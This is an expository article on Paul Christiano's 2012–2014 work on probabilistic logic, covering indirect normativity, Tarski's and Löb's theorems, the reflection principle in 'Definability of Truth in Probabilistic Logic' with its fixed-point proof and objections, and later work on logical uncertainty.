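# Paul Christiano on probabilistic logic and reflective reasoning, 2012–2014

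## The blog and the problems Christiano was trying to solve

Probabilistic logic assigns probabilities to the sentences of a formal language, whereas ordinary logic treats them only as true or false. Between 2012 and 2014 the computer scientist Paul Christiano used it to work on two linked problems. The first was how a reasoner can hold consistent beliefs about its own beliefs, which led to "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic" (2013), a paper he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. The second was how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it has not settled, which led to his report "Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics" (2014). Both came from his work with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studied the mathematical foundations of safe AI.

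### Ordinary Ideas

Ordinary Ideas was Christiano's personal blog, active by late 2011. By the time of the 2013 paper he was at the University of California, Berkeley. According to Filan (2021), he finished a PhD in 2017 in learning theory, the mathematical study of how algorithms learn from data. Only a few of the blog posts are relevant here, and they are more about how to specify an AI system's goal exactly than about logic. The theorems reached the public through MIRI and LessWrong, a discussion forum where several of the people involved wrote.

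In an early post, *Hazards for formal specifications*, dated 15 December 2011, Christiano (2011) described ways that a mathematical definition of a person could go wrong. One way to define a person is to take a record of what the person did and find the shortest computer program that reproduces it. The length of that program is the record's Kolmogorov complexity, a standard measure of simplicity. If the whole universe has a short description, the shortest program may describe the universe, and the definition would not single out the person. An agent with far greater computing resources could also simulate the person, alter the simulated surroundings and so control the answer.

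The blog's best-known post, *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012), followed on 21 April 2012. The term "indirect normativity" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* explains it as specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Christiano presented his version as, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

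Christiano announced the essay on LessWrong in *Formalizing value extrapolation*, where the discussion goes through the construction. Let H be a mathematical description of one human brain, found by a brute-force search for a model that fits neuroimaging data. Let T be an idealized computer with unlimited memory and time. In the definition, H sits at a terminal connected to T and can do whatever it likes, such as set up a pleasant environment, create simulated colleagues, simulate worlds like Earth, and think for as long as it takes. The process eventually outputs a single number, U, and the AI's goal is to make U as large as possible. U can depend on the AI's actions because H may use T to simulate the AI too and choose the number based on what the AI does.

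Nobody could run this computation, so an agent that pursues U has to act on beliefs about a result it will never see, although the definition completely determines that result. Christiano argued in the essay that the agent cannot grasp the exact form of U but can still have well-founded beliefs about which actions are good according to U. People can work out that torture is probably bad according to U, so an agent capable of any reasoning people can do can work that out too.

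A commenter on LessWrong disputed this condition. Suppose the brain data in the definition is replaced by its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint from which no practical computer can recover the original. The definition then begins with another brute-force search, for the data that match the hash. U is the same number as before, and people who know where the hash came from can still say that torturing humans is probably bad under U. An AI that cannot break the hash could not reach that conclusion from the definition alone. One reply was that the AI could use humans' models of one another, or ask people. The commenter answered that nobody knew how to formalize "torture" well enough for the AI to ask the question.

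The hash example shows that what a limited reasoner can sensibly believe about a number depends on how the definition describes that number, though the example does not show that the original definition is hopeless. The essay's argument needs some account of such beliefs. Christiano later said a basic concern about the 2012 proposal was that an AI might be able to acquire power but still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition of utility.

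### Sentences about sentences

A smaller difficulty in the same essay leads to the other problem. H might accidentally start a program on T that never stops, and then no number would ever come out. A time limit of a million years, for example, would catch most accidents, but H must eventually be free to run computations of any length, so no fixed limit would work. Christiano wrote that a complete safety net would run into "unresolvable issues with self-reference". Self-reference causes trouble for any reasoner with beliefs about its own beliefs.

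A formal language for arithmetic has symbols for numbers, addition and multiplication, but no obvious way to discuss sentences. Kurt Gödel gave every formula a code number, so that statements about formulas become statements about numbers, which the language can express. Here 'φ' denotes the code number of a sentence φ.

With codes in hand, one can build a sentence that refers to itself. Take any property B of numbers that the language can express. Let d(n) be the code of the sentence that results from taking the formula with code n and putting the number n in place of its variable. The formula "d(x) has property B" itself has a code; call it m. Now put m in place of x. The result is the sentence "d(m) has property B", and by the definition of d, the number d(m) is the code of this very sentence. So for every expressible property B there is a sentence G that holds exactly when its own code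 has property B:

G ⇔ B('G')

Alfred Tarski used this in the 1930s to show that no such language can define its own truth. Suppose it could. There would be a predicate True that satisfies, for every sentence φ of the language,

True('φ') ⇔ φ

Let B be the property of not being true. The construction then yields a sentence G with G ⇔ ¬True('G'), where ¬ means "not". This is the liar sentence, the formal version of "this sentence is false". But the requirement on True, applied to G, gives True('G') ⇔ G. Together these give G ⇔ ¬G, a contradiction. The argument assumes only two things about True, that the language can express it and that it meets the requirement for every sentence, so one of these assumptions must be dropped.

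Logicians have usually given up one or the other. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, which contains an excerpt from the 2013 paper, describes both choices. The more popular choice is a hierarchy of languages, in which a second language, the metalanguage, contains the truth predicate for the first, a third contains the truth predicate for the second, and so on. No language in the hierarchy contains its own truth predicate. This is awkward for a reasoner who wants to ask how reliable its own beliefs are, because the question always belongs one level above the beliefs.

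The alternative is to keep a single language and accept that sentences such as the liar are neither true nor false. Christiano and his co-authors found this "somewhat unsatisfying" because the language has no predicate that tests whether a sentence is undefined, and nothing limits how many sentences are undefined. This is a serious loss for someone interested in self-reference, because many properties worth reasoning about become undefined along with the paradoxes.

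### Trusting a successor

MIRI's practical worry was an AI that rewrites its own program. For example, software might control the gates of a reservoir and open one only after finding a proof, in some formal system S, that the town below will stay dry. Before replacing itself with a faster program that uses the same rule and the same system S, it needs a proof that the new program's actions will be safe. It cannot check those actions one at a time, because a faster program is useful for finding actions that the old one has not found. It has to argue more generally that the successor will open a gate only if S proves that this is safe, that whatever S proves is true, and that the town will therefore stay dry.

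It cannot take the middle step. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955, applies to any formal system S that includes enough arithmetic. If S proves the statement "if S proves φ, then φ", then S also proves φ. If S proved this statement for every φ, it would therefore prove every φ, including false ones. When φ is "0 = 1", the statement amounts to the claim that S is consistent, and Gödel had shown that no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency.

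The old program could approve a successor that uses a weaker system, since strong systems can often prove weaker ones sound. But that successor could only approve one weaker still, so the systems would get weaker with each generation, a problem called the Löb obstacle. Switching from proofs to probabilities does not obviously solve this. We might want a reasoner to be more than 90 percent confident that if it gives a claim 90 percent probability, the claim is true. It is unclear whether it can be without also coming to believe claims for which it has no evidence.

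### Knowing every theorem

Self-reference also casts doubt on the idea that a good reasoner accepts every consequence of what it accepts. Participants in the LessWrong discussion *Some thoughts on AI philosophy and safety* considered a program A that tries to print as many true statements as it can without making a mistake. The statement "A never prints this statement" is true if A makes no mistakes, but A cannot print it without making it false. A can do well by printing "A never contradicts itself", but it cannot then print everything that follows from that. One participant concluded that, contrary to what most mathematicians would guess, a program that does well at this task prints a set of statements that is not closed under logical inference.

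A more ordinary reason why real reasoners do not accept every consequence of their beliefs is that they have not worked them all out. For example, the definition of pi settles which digit is in decimal position 10^100, and a child could follow the rules for computing it, given enough time, but nobody has done so. A person offered a bet on the digit would sensibly give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about 1/10. This is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows, rather than uncertainty due to missing observations of the outside world.

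Logical omniscience, the assumption that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, rules out uncertainty about what those beliefs imply. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience*, points out the absurd result that anyone who knows the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, knows all its theorems. Programmers rely on the assumption being false when they use a pseudorandom number generator, which turns a short secret seed into a long string of bits. An omniscient reasoner who had seen enough of the string could deduce the seed and predict the next bit almost with certainty. For anyone else, one half is a reasonable probability that the next bit is a 1.

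Standard probability theory assumes logical omniscience, as the definition of coherence shows. Work on assigning probabilities to sentences was well under way before Christiano took it up. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) opens with a 1982 remark on it by the logician Haim Gaifman. The paper's own motivation is that sophisticated software needs one language for both structured knowledge and uncertainty.

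The central notion uses models. A model of a language is a possible interpretation of it, a complete imaginary world in which every sentence is either true or false. Spread a total weight of 1 over the models in any way at all, and let ℙ(φ) be the weight of those in which φ is true. A function ℙ that arises like this is a coherent probability function. One can also describe coherence by rules that do not mention models:

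- Logically equivalent sentences have the same probability.
- A sentence that is true in every model has probability 1.
- For any sentences φ and ψ, ℙ(φ) = ℙ(φ and ψ) + ℙ(φ and not ψ).

The rules imply that contradictions have probability 0 without a separate rule saying so. If q is a contradiction, then "q and q" and "q and not q" are both equivalent to q, so the third rule gives ℙ(q) = ℙ(q) + ℙ(q), and therefore ℙ(q) = 0.

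Now suppose ℙ gives probability 1 to each axiom of arithmetic, and let φ be a theorem. A proof of φ uses only finitely many axioms. For each of these axioms, the models in which it fails have total weight 0, and because there are finitely many axioms, the models in which at least one fails also have total weight 0. In all the remaining models the axioms hold, so φ holds too, and ℙ(φ) = 1. This is true however long the proof is. Arithmetic proves which digit of pi is in position 10^100, so a coherent ℙ gives that digit probability 1 and the other nine probability 0. It also gives probability 1 to the statement that the two versions of Christiano's U, with and without the hash, are the same number, which removes the difference between them that mattered to a limited AI.

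Coherence still allows uncertainty about sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute. Peano arithmetic cannot settle whether it is consistent, so there are models in which the answer is yes and models in which it is no. A coherent function might put weight 0.99 on the first kind and 0.01 on the second. The 2013 paper works with coherent functions and relies on this freedom. It does not help with uncertainty about the digit of pi, which the 2014 report addresses.

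### The November 2012 workshop

In November 2012 Christiano joined Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász for a week at MIRI's first workshop on logic, probability and reflection. Yudkowsky was a researcher at MIRI, and Herreshoff and Bárász worked at Google. Christiano brought the idea behind the 2013 paper, and MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013), a notice of a talk he later gave at Harvard, credits him with it. A language cannot contain its own truth predicate, but perhaps it could contain a symbol P for the probabilities that a coherent function ℙ assigns to its sentences, with ℙ giving accurate probabilities to statements about P. Such a function would in effect describe itself. Christiano proposed to show that one exists using a fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that under certain conditions a given operation leaves some object unchanged.

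The four spent the week proving that their first attempts either could not work or would not help an AI that modifies itself. A day after the workshop was due to end, they had a version that seemed like it might work.

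## A probability function that can describe itself

MIRI released an early draft of the paper on 22 March 2013. The paper starts with a base language L, such as the language of arithmetic, and a consistent set of axioms T in L. Adding one symbol, P, gives a larger language, L′. P takes the code of a sentence and returns a number, so L′ contains sentences such as P('φ') < 0.5, where φ may itself contain P. The goal is to find a coherent probability function ℙ on the sentences of L′ that gives probability 1 to every axiom in T and is accurately described by P.

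Coherence alone does not make the description accurate. The axioms in T place no conditions on P, so without the reflection principle, a coherent ℙ could give probability 1 to both φ and the sentence P('φ') = 0.

### The exact principle fails

The natural version of the principle applies to every sentence φ of L′ and all rational numbers a and b:

a < ℙ(φ) < b if and only if ℙ(a < P('φ') < b) = 1

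The left side is a fact about ℙ, stated outside the formal language. On the right side, ℙ gives probability 1 to a sentence in that language. The principle uses intervals with rational endpoints because the language has a name for every rational number but not for every real number.

No coherent function satisfies this principle. The method that produces the liar sentence also produces a sentence G with

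G ⇔ P('G') < 1

Suppose ℙ(G) < 1. Then ℙ(G) lies between −1 and 1, so the principle implies that ℙ gives probability 1 to −1 < P('G') < 1. This makes G certain, so ℙ(G) = 1, a contradiction. Now suppose ℙ(G) = 1. Then ℙ gives probability 1 to P('G') < 1. The principle for the interval from −1 to 2 implies that ℙ also gives probability 1 to P('G') > −1. Reading the principle from right to left then gives ℙ(G) < 1, again a contradiction.

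### The principle that can hold

The paper keeps only the left-to-right direction:

if a < ℙ(φ) < b, then ℙ(a < P('φ') < b) = 1

The first half of the refutation still works, so ℙ(G) must be 1. The second half fails because it relied on the dropped direction. A reasoner with these probabilities is certain that P('G') is less than 1, although the real value is exactly 1. For every rational number below 1, such as 0.999, it is also certain that P('G') is greater than that number. Its error about its own probability is therefore smaller than any positive rational number.

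Something close to the other direction follows for closed intervals, which include their endpoints. Suppose ℙ(φ) lies outside the interval from a to b, for instance below a. Then −1 < ℙ(φ) < a, so ℙ gives probability 1 to P('φ') < a and probability 0 to a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b. The same argument works above b. Turned around, this means:

if ℙ(a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ ℙ(φ) ≤ b

So if ℙ gives a closed interval any positive probability, however small, the real value is in that interval.

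Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), which announced the result on LessWrong, illustrates it with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." In the formal language, this is a sentence H with H ⇔ P('H') < 0.3. If ℙ(H) were 0.2, ℙ would assign probability 1 to P('H') < 0.3, so H would have probability 1, not 0.2. If ℙ(H) were 0.4, ℙ would assign probability 1 to P('H') > 0.3, so H would have probability 0, not 0.4. Every other value except 0.3 leads to the same kind of contradiction.

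At 0.3 the principle only requires ℙ to assign probability 1 to P('H') lying in intervals that extend to both sides of 0.3, such as the one from 0.2999 to 0.3001. These intervals don't settle which side P('H') is on, so ℙ can give probability 0.3 to P('H') being slightly below 0.3 and probability 0.7 to it being 0.3 or slightly more. H then has probability 0.3, as required. This assignment would not violate the exact principle either, because ℙ does not assign probability 1 to P('H') being below 0.3. The refutation needed a sentence about the bound 1, because a probability cannot be greater than 1.

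### Why such a function exists

These examples show that single sentences cause no contradiction, but ℙ has to satisfy the principle for all sentences at once. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, another LessWrong post, goes through the paper's proof that this is possible.

The proof treats each probability function as a point in a space with infinitely many dimensions, one for each sentence of L′. The coordinates of the point are the probabilities. Let A be the set of coherent functions that give probability 1 to all of T. It has three properties that the proof needs:

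- A is not empty. Since T is consistent, it has a model, and a function can put all its weight on that model.
- A is convex, which means that any mixture of two functions in A, such as 40 percent of one and 60 percent of the other, is also in A. Mixing two ways of spreading weight over models gives a third way.
- A is compact, which here means that every infinite sequence of functions in A has a subsequence that converges to a function in A. The space of all lists of numbers between 0 and 1 is compact by Tychonoff's theorem, and a limit of coherent functions is coherent because each rule of coherence involves only a few sentences at a time.

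For each ℙ in A, let f(ℙ) be the set of functions in A that give probability 1 to every sentence a < P('φ') < b for which ℙ(φ) is between a and b. These functions describe ℙ correctly, though they may describe themselves wrongly. If ℙ belongs to f(ℙ), then ℙ describes itself correctly, which is exactly what the reflection principle requires.

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a ℙ exists if the sets f(ℙ) meet three conditions. Two of these are that every set is nonempty and convex. The sets are nonempty because we can make any finite part of the list for ℙ true by choosing suitable rational values for P, which T allows because it does not mention P. A basic theorem of logic then implies that T has a model in which the whole list is true, and a function with all its weight on that model is in f(ℙ). The sets are convex because a mixture of two functions that both give a sentence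 probability 1 also gives it probability 1.

The last condition is that f has a closed graph. This means that if ℙ₁, ℙ₂, ... converges to ℙ, Q₁, Q₂, ... converges to Q, and each Qₙ describes the corresponding ℙₙ correctly, then Q describes ℙ correctly. To check this, suppose a < ℙ(φ) < b for some sentence φ. For all large enough n, ℙₙ(φ) is also strictly between a and b, so Qₙ gives probability 1 to a < P('φ') < b. Since the Qₙ converge to Q, Q does too.

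This step would fail for closed intervals. If ℙ(φ) were exactly the lower endpoint a, the values ℙₙ(φ) could approach a from below without entering the interval, and the functions Qₙ would not have to assign the interval any probability. The fixed-point theorem therefore applies only because the reflection principle allows an infinitesimal error.

The sentence H shows how the theorem works in one dimension. We can graph the probabilities that functions in f(ℙ) can give H against ℙ(H). If ℙ(H) is below 0.3, the only possible probability is 1, and if it is above 0.3, the only one is 0. At 0.3, the functions can give H any probability from 0 to 1, so the graph contains a vertical line that crosses the diagonal, where the two coordinates are equal, at 0.3. An ordinary function could drop from 1 to 0 without meeting the diagonal.

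Kakutani's original theorem covers only finite-dimensional spaces. Readers of the draft pointed out that the proof needs a later, infinite-dimensional version, which one of them found in a textbook by Aliprantis and Border. The theorem shows that a fixed point exists but not how to find it, and no computer program could compute ℙ in any case.

### Objections to the draft

One reader found that the main theorem was trivial as the draft stated it, because the reflection principle covered the sentences of L instead of those of L′. Sentences of L do not contain P, so the principle did not apply to any self-referential sentence. One could pick a single model of T, assign probability 1 to every sentence of L that is true in it and 0 to the rest, and let P record these values. The authors replied that the statement was missing a prime mark and that their proof already established the stronger claim.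 The corrected principle rules out a function with only the values 0 and 1, because the sentence "my probability is less than 0.5" would have to have probability 1 if it had probability 0, and 0 if it had 1.

The same reader objected more broadly that the paper does not show that ℙ is definable in L and might be bringing in a metalanguage unnoticed. Correcting the typo does not answer this objection. The theorem establishes that L′ has a symbol with the right properties, but stating those properties still requires describing ℙ from outside.

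Another worry was that the reflection principle's implication runs only one way. Some theories of truth keep the rule "if φ, then φ is true" but drop its converse, so too many sentences count as true. If the principle worked this way, ℙ might satisfy it by giving probability 1 to every statement about P. Coherence prevents this, because P('φ') has only one value in each model, so ℙ cannot give probability 1 both to P('φ') being below 0.2 and to it being above 0.4. The closed-interval result also gives the converse, except at the endpoints. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, one of the authors compared the remaining gap to programming, where programmers do not rely on exact comparisons between decimal numbers.

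Another commenter said the gap would be easier to accept with a proof that nothing better was possible, and asked about closed intervals. The authors answered that they had tried these without success. Closed intervals fail because of the sentence H. If the left-to-right principle held for them, then ℙ(H) = 0.3 would make ℙ certain that P('H') is at least 0.3, and H would have probability 0. The principle already excludes all other values, so no possible value would be left for ℙ(H).

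### What the function cannot assert

ℙ satisfies the reflection principle, but it cannot give probability 1 to the general statement that it does. Take the sentence G again, for which ℙ(G) = 1, and write one case of the principle inside the formal language:

if −1 < P('G') < 1, then P('−1 < P('G') < 1') = 1

Suppose ℙ gave this statement probability 1. It already gives probability 1 to the part after "if", so it would have to give probability 1 to the conclusion. In the conclusion, P gives probability 1 to a sentence equivalent to G. As long as ℙ also gives probability 1 to P having the same value for these two equivalent sentences, it would give probability 1 to P('G') = 1. But ℙ gives probability 1 to P('G') < 1.

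Christiano said in the discussion that ℙ gives the general principle probability 0. A reasoner with these probabilities would estimate each of its own probabilities accurately and yet be certain that the general principle has exceptions. This is a serious limitation if the aim is a reasoner that trusts its own reasoning in general. The paper considers weaker principles, but leaves open whether any that are strong enough to be interesting could be both true of ℙ and certain according to ℙ.

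A related restriction is that the proof assumes T does not mention P. Arithmetic has an induction axiom for each property the language can express: if 0 has the property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. The draft's theorem therefore covers induction only for properties expressible without P. A commenter suggested allowing P in T as long as T is consistent with the list of interval sentences for every coherent ℙ, and one author agreed that this looked workable.

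### Infinitesimals and the meaning of the result

P must sometimes take values that are not ordinary numbers. Consider a sentence Z with Z ⇔ P('Z') = 0. If ℙ(Z) were greater than 1/n for some positive whole number n, ℙ would assign probability 1 to P('Z') > 1/n. Z would then have probability 0, which is a contradiction. So ℙ(Z) = 0, and ℙ assigns probability 1 to P('Z') ≠ 0. For every positive whole number n, ℙ also assigns probability 1 to P('Z') being within 1/n of 0. No ordinary number is both nonzero and that close to 0. All the weight in ℙ, except a part with total weight 0, must therefore be on nonstandard models, whose number systems contain infinitesimals. One commenter pictured ℙ(φ) as the ordinary number infinitely close to P('φ').

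Christiano presented the result at Harvard on 15 October 2013, and MIRI published a video of the talk. In the abstract, published in MIRI's *Upcoming Talks at Harvard and MIT* (2013), he said he would argue that the result "significantly undercuts the philosophical significance of Tarski's undefinability theorem". The paper ends with a similar point, attributing Tarski's result in part to the "infinite precision" that complete certainty requires.

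There is a good argument for this view. Suppose T contains every true sentence of arithmetic. Then ℙ gives each true sentence of arithmetic probability 1 and each false one probability 0. For any sentence φ of arithmetic, ℙ therefore gives the sentence P('φ') > 0.5 probability 1 if φ is true and 0 if φ is false. So P can serve as a truth predicate for arithmetic, and unlike the predicates in Tarski's hierarchy of languages, it also applies to sentences that contain it.

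Besides the tiny numerical error, ℙ also violates the Gaifman condition, which requires the probability that some number has a property to be the limit, as n grows, of the probabilities that at least one of 0, 1, ..., n has it. ℙ assigns probability 1 to P('Z') being nonzero. The usual axioms prove that any nonzero number is further from 0 than 1/k for some positive whole number k, so ℙ also assigns probability 1 to there being such a k for P('Z'). But it assigns probability 0 to any particular k having this property. Campbell-Moore (2015) raises this objection to the paper in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*.

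### Giving up single probabilities

Sentences about their own probability can also arise without Gödel's coding. *Self-Referential Probability*, Campbell-Moore's doctoral thesis (2016), gives the example of Alice, whose insecure boss will promote her if and only if she is less than 50 percent confident that she will get the promotion. If Alice knows this and knows how confident she is, no degree of confidence makes sense. If her confidence is below 50 percent, she should be certain that she will get the promotion, and otherwise she should be certain that she won't.

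Campbell-Moore's solution in the 2015 paper builds on Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth. Kripke evaluated sentences in stages. The sentence 0 = 0 does not mention truth, so it gets a verdict at once, and the sentence "'0 = 0' is true" gets one at the next stage. The liar sentence never gets a verdict, because it could get one only after it already had one.

To add probability, she uses a set of possible worlds. Each world has the ordinary whole numbers and a distribution of weight over all the worlds, which represents what an agent in that world considers likely. At each stage, the sentence "φ has probability at least α" becomes true in a world if that world's distribution gives a total weight of at least α to the worlds where φ is already true. It becomes false if the distribution gives a total weight of more than 1 − α to the worlds where φ is already false. Otherwise it stays undecided.

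Suppose φ is true in worlds with weight 1/3, false in worlds with weight 1/3 and undecided in the rest. Then it is true that φ has probability at least 0.3 and false that it has probability at least 0.7, but the claim that it has probability at least 0.5 gets no verdict. Later stages add verdicts without reversing any, and eventually another stage changes nothing. If φ is still undecided in the same worlds at that point, its probability is the range from 1/3 to 2/3. The sentence "This sentence has probability less than 1/2" never gets a verdict in any world, so its range is from 0 to 1.

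This approach can satisfy a suitable version of the Gaifman condition. It also allows agents to know their own probabilities, provided we state the principle with a truth predicate: if it is true that φ has probability at least α, then the agent is certain that φ has probability at least α. The condition "it is true that" excludes the undecided sentences, which cause the contradictions.

However, some laws of probability no longer hold. Campbell-Moore notes in her thesis that even the liar sentence joined by "or" to its own negation does not get probability 1. She also develops an alternative that keeps classical logic and ordinary probabilities, but it produces an endless sequence of interpretations of the language, and it is hard to identify any one of them as correct.

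### Axioms for a reasoner's own probabilities

Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024), in *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, start from axioms instead of models. "Type-free" means that the probability symbol, Pr, can apply to sentences that contain it. Their basic system has classical logic, the usual laws of probability for finite combinations of sentences, and a rule that whenever the system proves φ, it also proves Pr('φ') = 1.

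They also study a version with the Gaifman condition as an axiom. This system is consistent, but for some property it proves that some whole number has the property and also proves, for each particular number 0, 1, 2 and so on, that the number lacks it. Their 2022 preprint, *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, calls this defect almost as bad as full inconsistency. They recommend the basic system, which does not have the defect, for studying principles about rational belief.

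One such principle is that a reasoner who is certain of something is certain of being certain:

if Pr('φ') = 1, then Pr('Pr('φ') = 1') = 1

Adding this as an axiom makes the basic system inconsistent. Take a sentence λ equivalent to "Pr('λ') is not 1", and suppose Pr('λ') = 1. By the new axiom, the reasoner is certain that Pr('λ') = 1, which is equivalent to the negation of λ. It would then be certain of both λ and its negation, which the laws of probability forbid. The system therefore proves that Pr('λ') is not 1, which is equivalent to λ. But once it has proved λ, the rule gives Pr('λ') = 1, a contradiction.

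The system is consistent with the converse principle, that a reasoner who is certain of being certain of φ is certain of φ. Many philosophers also accept, as a law of rational belief, that one's probability for φ, conditional on that probability being a, should be a. Cieśliński and colleagues show that this principle is inconsistent with the system, using another sentence of the same kind, "my probability is less than 1".

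These proofs apply the system's rule to conclusions drawn from the new principle, so they depend on the reasoner being certain of what follows from it. Cieśliński and colleagues point out that their refutation of the first principle does not rule out a probability function that happens to satisfy that principle for every sentence.

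## Assigning probabilities with limited reasoning power

A real reasoner could not use the function ℙ from the 2013 paper, because no computer program can calculate its values. In the discussion of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a reader asked whether ℙ might become computable if the reflection principle required only near-certainty about ℙ's own probabilities. A commenter answered that the obstacle comes from the probabilities ℙ assigns to sentences of ordinary arithmetic, not from the reflection principle. No program can give every theorem of Peano arithmetic a probability above 1/2 and every sentence the theory refutes a probability below 1/2.

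The proof uses another sentence that refers to itself. Suppose a program f did this, and always finished with some value f('φ') for each sentence φ. Arithmetic can describe programs, so there is a sentence D with

D ⇔ f('D') ≤ 1/2

Arithmetic can also prove the result of any computation that finishes, by following its steps. If f('D') is at most 1/2, arithmetic proves D, so f should have given D more than 1/2. If f('D') is more than 1/2, arithmetic refutes D, so f should have given D less than 1/2. Either way, f gets D wrong, even though anyone could settle D by running f.

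*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) describes a coherent probability function as the state of knowledge a reasoner might reach after thinking forever. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) adds that coherence does not capture how people change their minds just by thinking longer.

### Truth and belief

In the discussion of the 2013 paper, Abram Demski compared the new system with his own method for assigning probabilities to sentences, published in 2012. Christiano replied that the new system was "a definition of truth rather than a definition of beliefs". A definition of truth does not need to come with a procedure, since a sentence can be true even if nobody ever finds out, but a reasoner must have beliefs by the time it acts, because they guide its actions.

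In the same discussion, Christiano illustrates this role of beliefs with a machine that chooses its actions using the judgments of a box O. If O outputs "don't trust O", the machine keeps using O's judgments, because that is how it works, but it also tries to replace itself with a machine that uses a better box. Building that machine requires a box that can deliver its judgments in time, which ℙ cannot do.

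In October 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, said that Christiano was further developing the ideas from the November 2012 workshop, according to Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). "Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics" followed in 2014. According to the announcement, MIRI's *New report*, Christiano wanted to take a broader look at probabilistic reasoning "from an algorithmic perspective" before he returned to reflection and truth.

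### Which consistency rules to keep

In his 2014 report, Christiano proposes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to sentences of first-order logic (the logic of "and", "not", "for every" and "there is") and updates them when observations come in. He calls the algorithm tractable, which usually means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Logics for Mind-Building Should Have Computational Meaning* recommended it as a "not merely computable but tractable" method for a given set of sentences. In the abstract, Christiano says the main difficulty is relaxing the requirement of logical consistency enough for a limited reasoner to meet it, while keeping useful inferences and correct updates.

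The question of which rules to relax had already come up on LessWrong, where an early post, *Where does uncertainty come from*, asked which sets of rules a reasoner's beliefs can satisfy at the same time, and which they should satisfy. One troublesome rule is that B must be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. A reasoner who is certain of the axioms and follows this rule must also be certain of every theorem. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) cites Christiano's report and earlier work by the philosopher Ian Hacking for the proposal to suspend this rule until someone has proved the implication.

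This example, with invented numbers, shows what consistency means for a reasoner who has checked only a few sentences. Suppose P(A) = 0.9 and P(A implies B) = 0.8. "A implies B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so the probability of that combination is 0.2. The probability that A and B are both true is then 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. A is false with probability 0.1, and in that case B may be true or false, so P(B) must lie between 0.7 and 0.8. The reasoner can work this out without knowing what A and B mean or checking any other sentence.

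Suppose P(B) = 0.75 and a third sentence, C, has probability 0.6. A very long proof, which the reasoner has not found, shows that exactly one of B and C is true. The two probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.35. Someone who has the proof can charge the reasoner 75 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if B is true, and 60 cents for a similar ticket on C. The reasoner pays $1.35 and is certain to get back only $1.

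A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, and a traditional argument for the laws of probability is that obeying them prevents such losses. But a bookmaker who knows even one logical fact that the reasoner does not can still arrange such bets, a point that Garrabrant and colleagues credit to the philosopher Ellery Eells. A reasoner that is not omniscient therefore cannot be safe from every bookmaker and can at best avoid losses from the relationships it has noticed.

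A tractable algorithm probably cannot avoid every inconsistency in the probabilities it assigns, even among sentences that involve no mathematics. A hundred sentences can be true or false in more than 10^30 combinations, and deciding whether a list of probabilities is consistent is NP-hard even if the only logical words are "and", "or" and "not". Most computer scientists believe that no efficient method solves an NP-hard problem in every case.

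Some inconsistencies would also interfere with learning from evidence. The usual way to update on an observation E is to replace the probability of a hypothesis H with P(H and E) / P(E). Suppose, again with invented numbers, that P(E) = 0.5, while "H and E" and "not H and E" each have probability 0.3. After observing E, the reasoner would give both H and its negation a probability of 0.6. To prevent this, the probabilities of "H and E" and "not H and E" must add up to P(E), at least for the hypotheses and observations the reasoner is comparing.

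### Choosing the first probabilities

Consistency allowed any value of P(B) between 0.7 and 0.8, so a reasoner also needs a way to choose one. Christiano could build on several earlier proposals. Gaifman had developed the notion of coherence in 1964, but any way of spreading weight over models gives a coherent function, so coherence alone does not determine which function to use. In later work on limited reasoners, Gaifman showed that logically equivalent sentences can have different probabilities without the theory losing much of its elegance.

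Marcus Hutter and three co-authors looked for a way to choose. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* they ask what probability other sentences should have, given the probabilities of some sentences. They start from a non-dogmatic prior, an initial assignment that reserves certainty for what logic settles, and then use the principle of minimum relative entropy. Among all the distributions Q that match the given probabilities, this principle selects the one that departs least from the prior Q₀, as measured by

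Σ Q(w) log(Q(w) / Q₀(w))

where w ranges over the possible cases. In the example with A and B, let the prior give the four combinations of truth values equal weight. The given probabilities fix the two cases where A is true at 0.7 and 0.2. The principle splits the remaining 0.1 equally, as the prior does, so P(B) = 0.75.

Demski's method generates a theory at random by drawing sentences one at a time, with short sentences more likely than long ones, and keeping each sentence that is consistent with those already kept. If this continues forever, the result is a complete theory, one that settles every sentence. The initial probability of φ is the chance that this theory contains φ. Every sentence that does not contradict itself has a positive probability, because it might be drawn first.

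The method can also start with the axioms of arithmetic. These axioms cannot settle whether arithmetic is consistent, so the false sentence "arithmetic is inconsistent" also has a positive probability, such as 0.01. Demski pointed out in the discussion of the 2013 paper that no amount of testing could eliminate this probability. If the first million proofs contain no contradiction, this fact is provable in arithmetic, so the method already gives it probability 1, and checking the proofs leaves the 0.01 unchanged.

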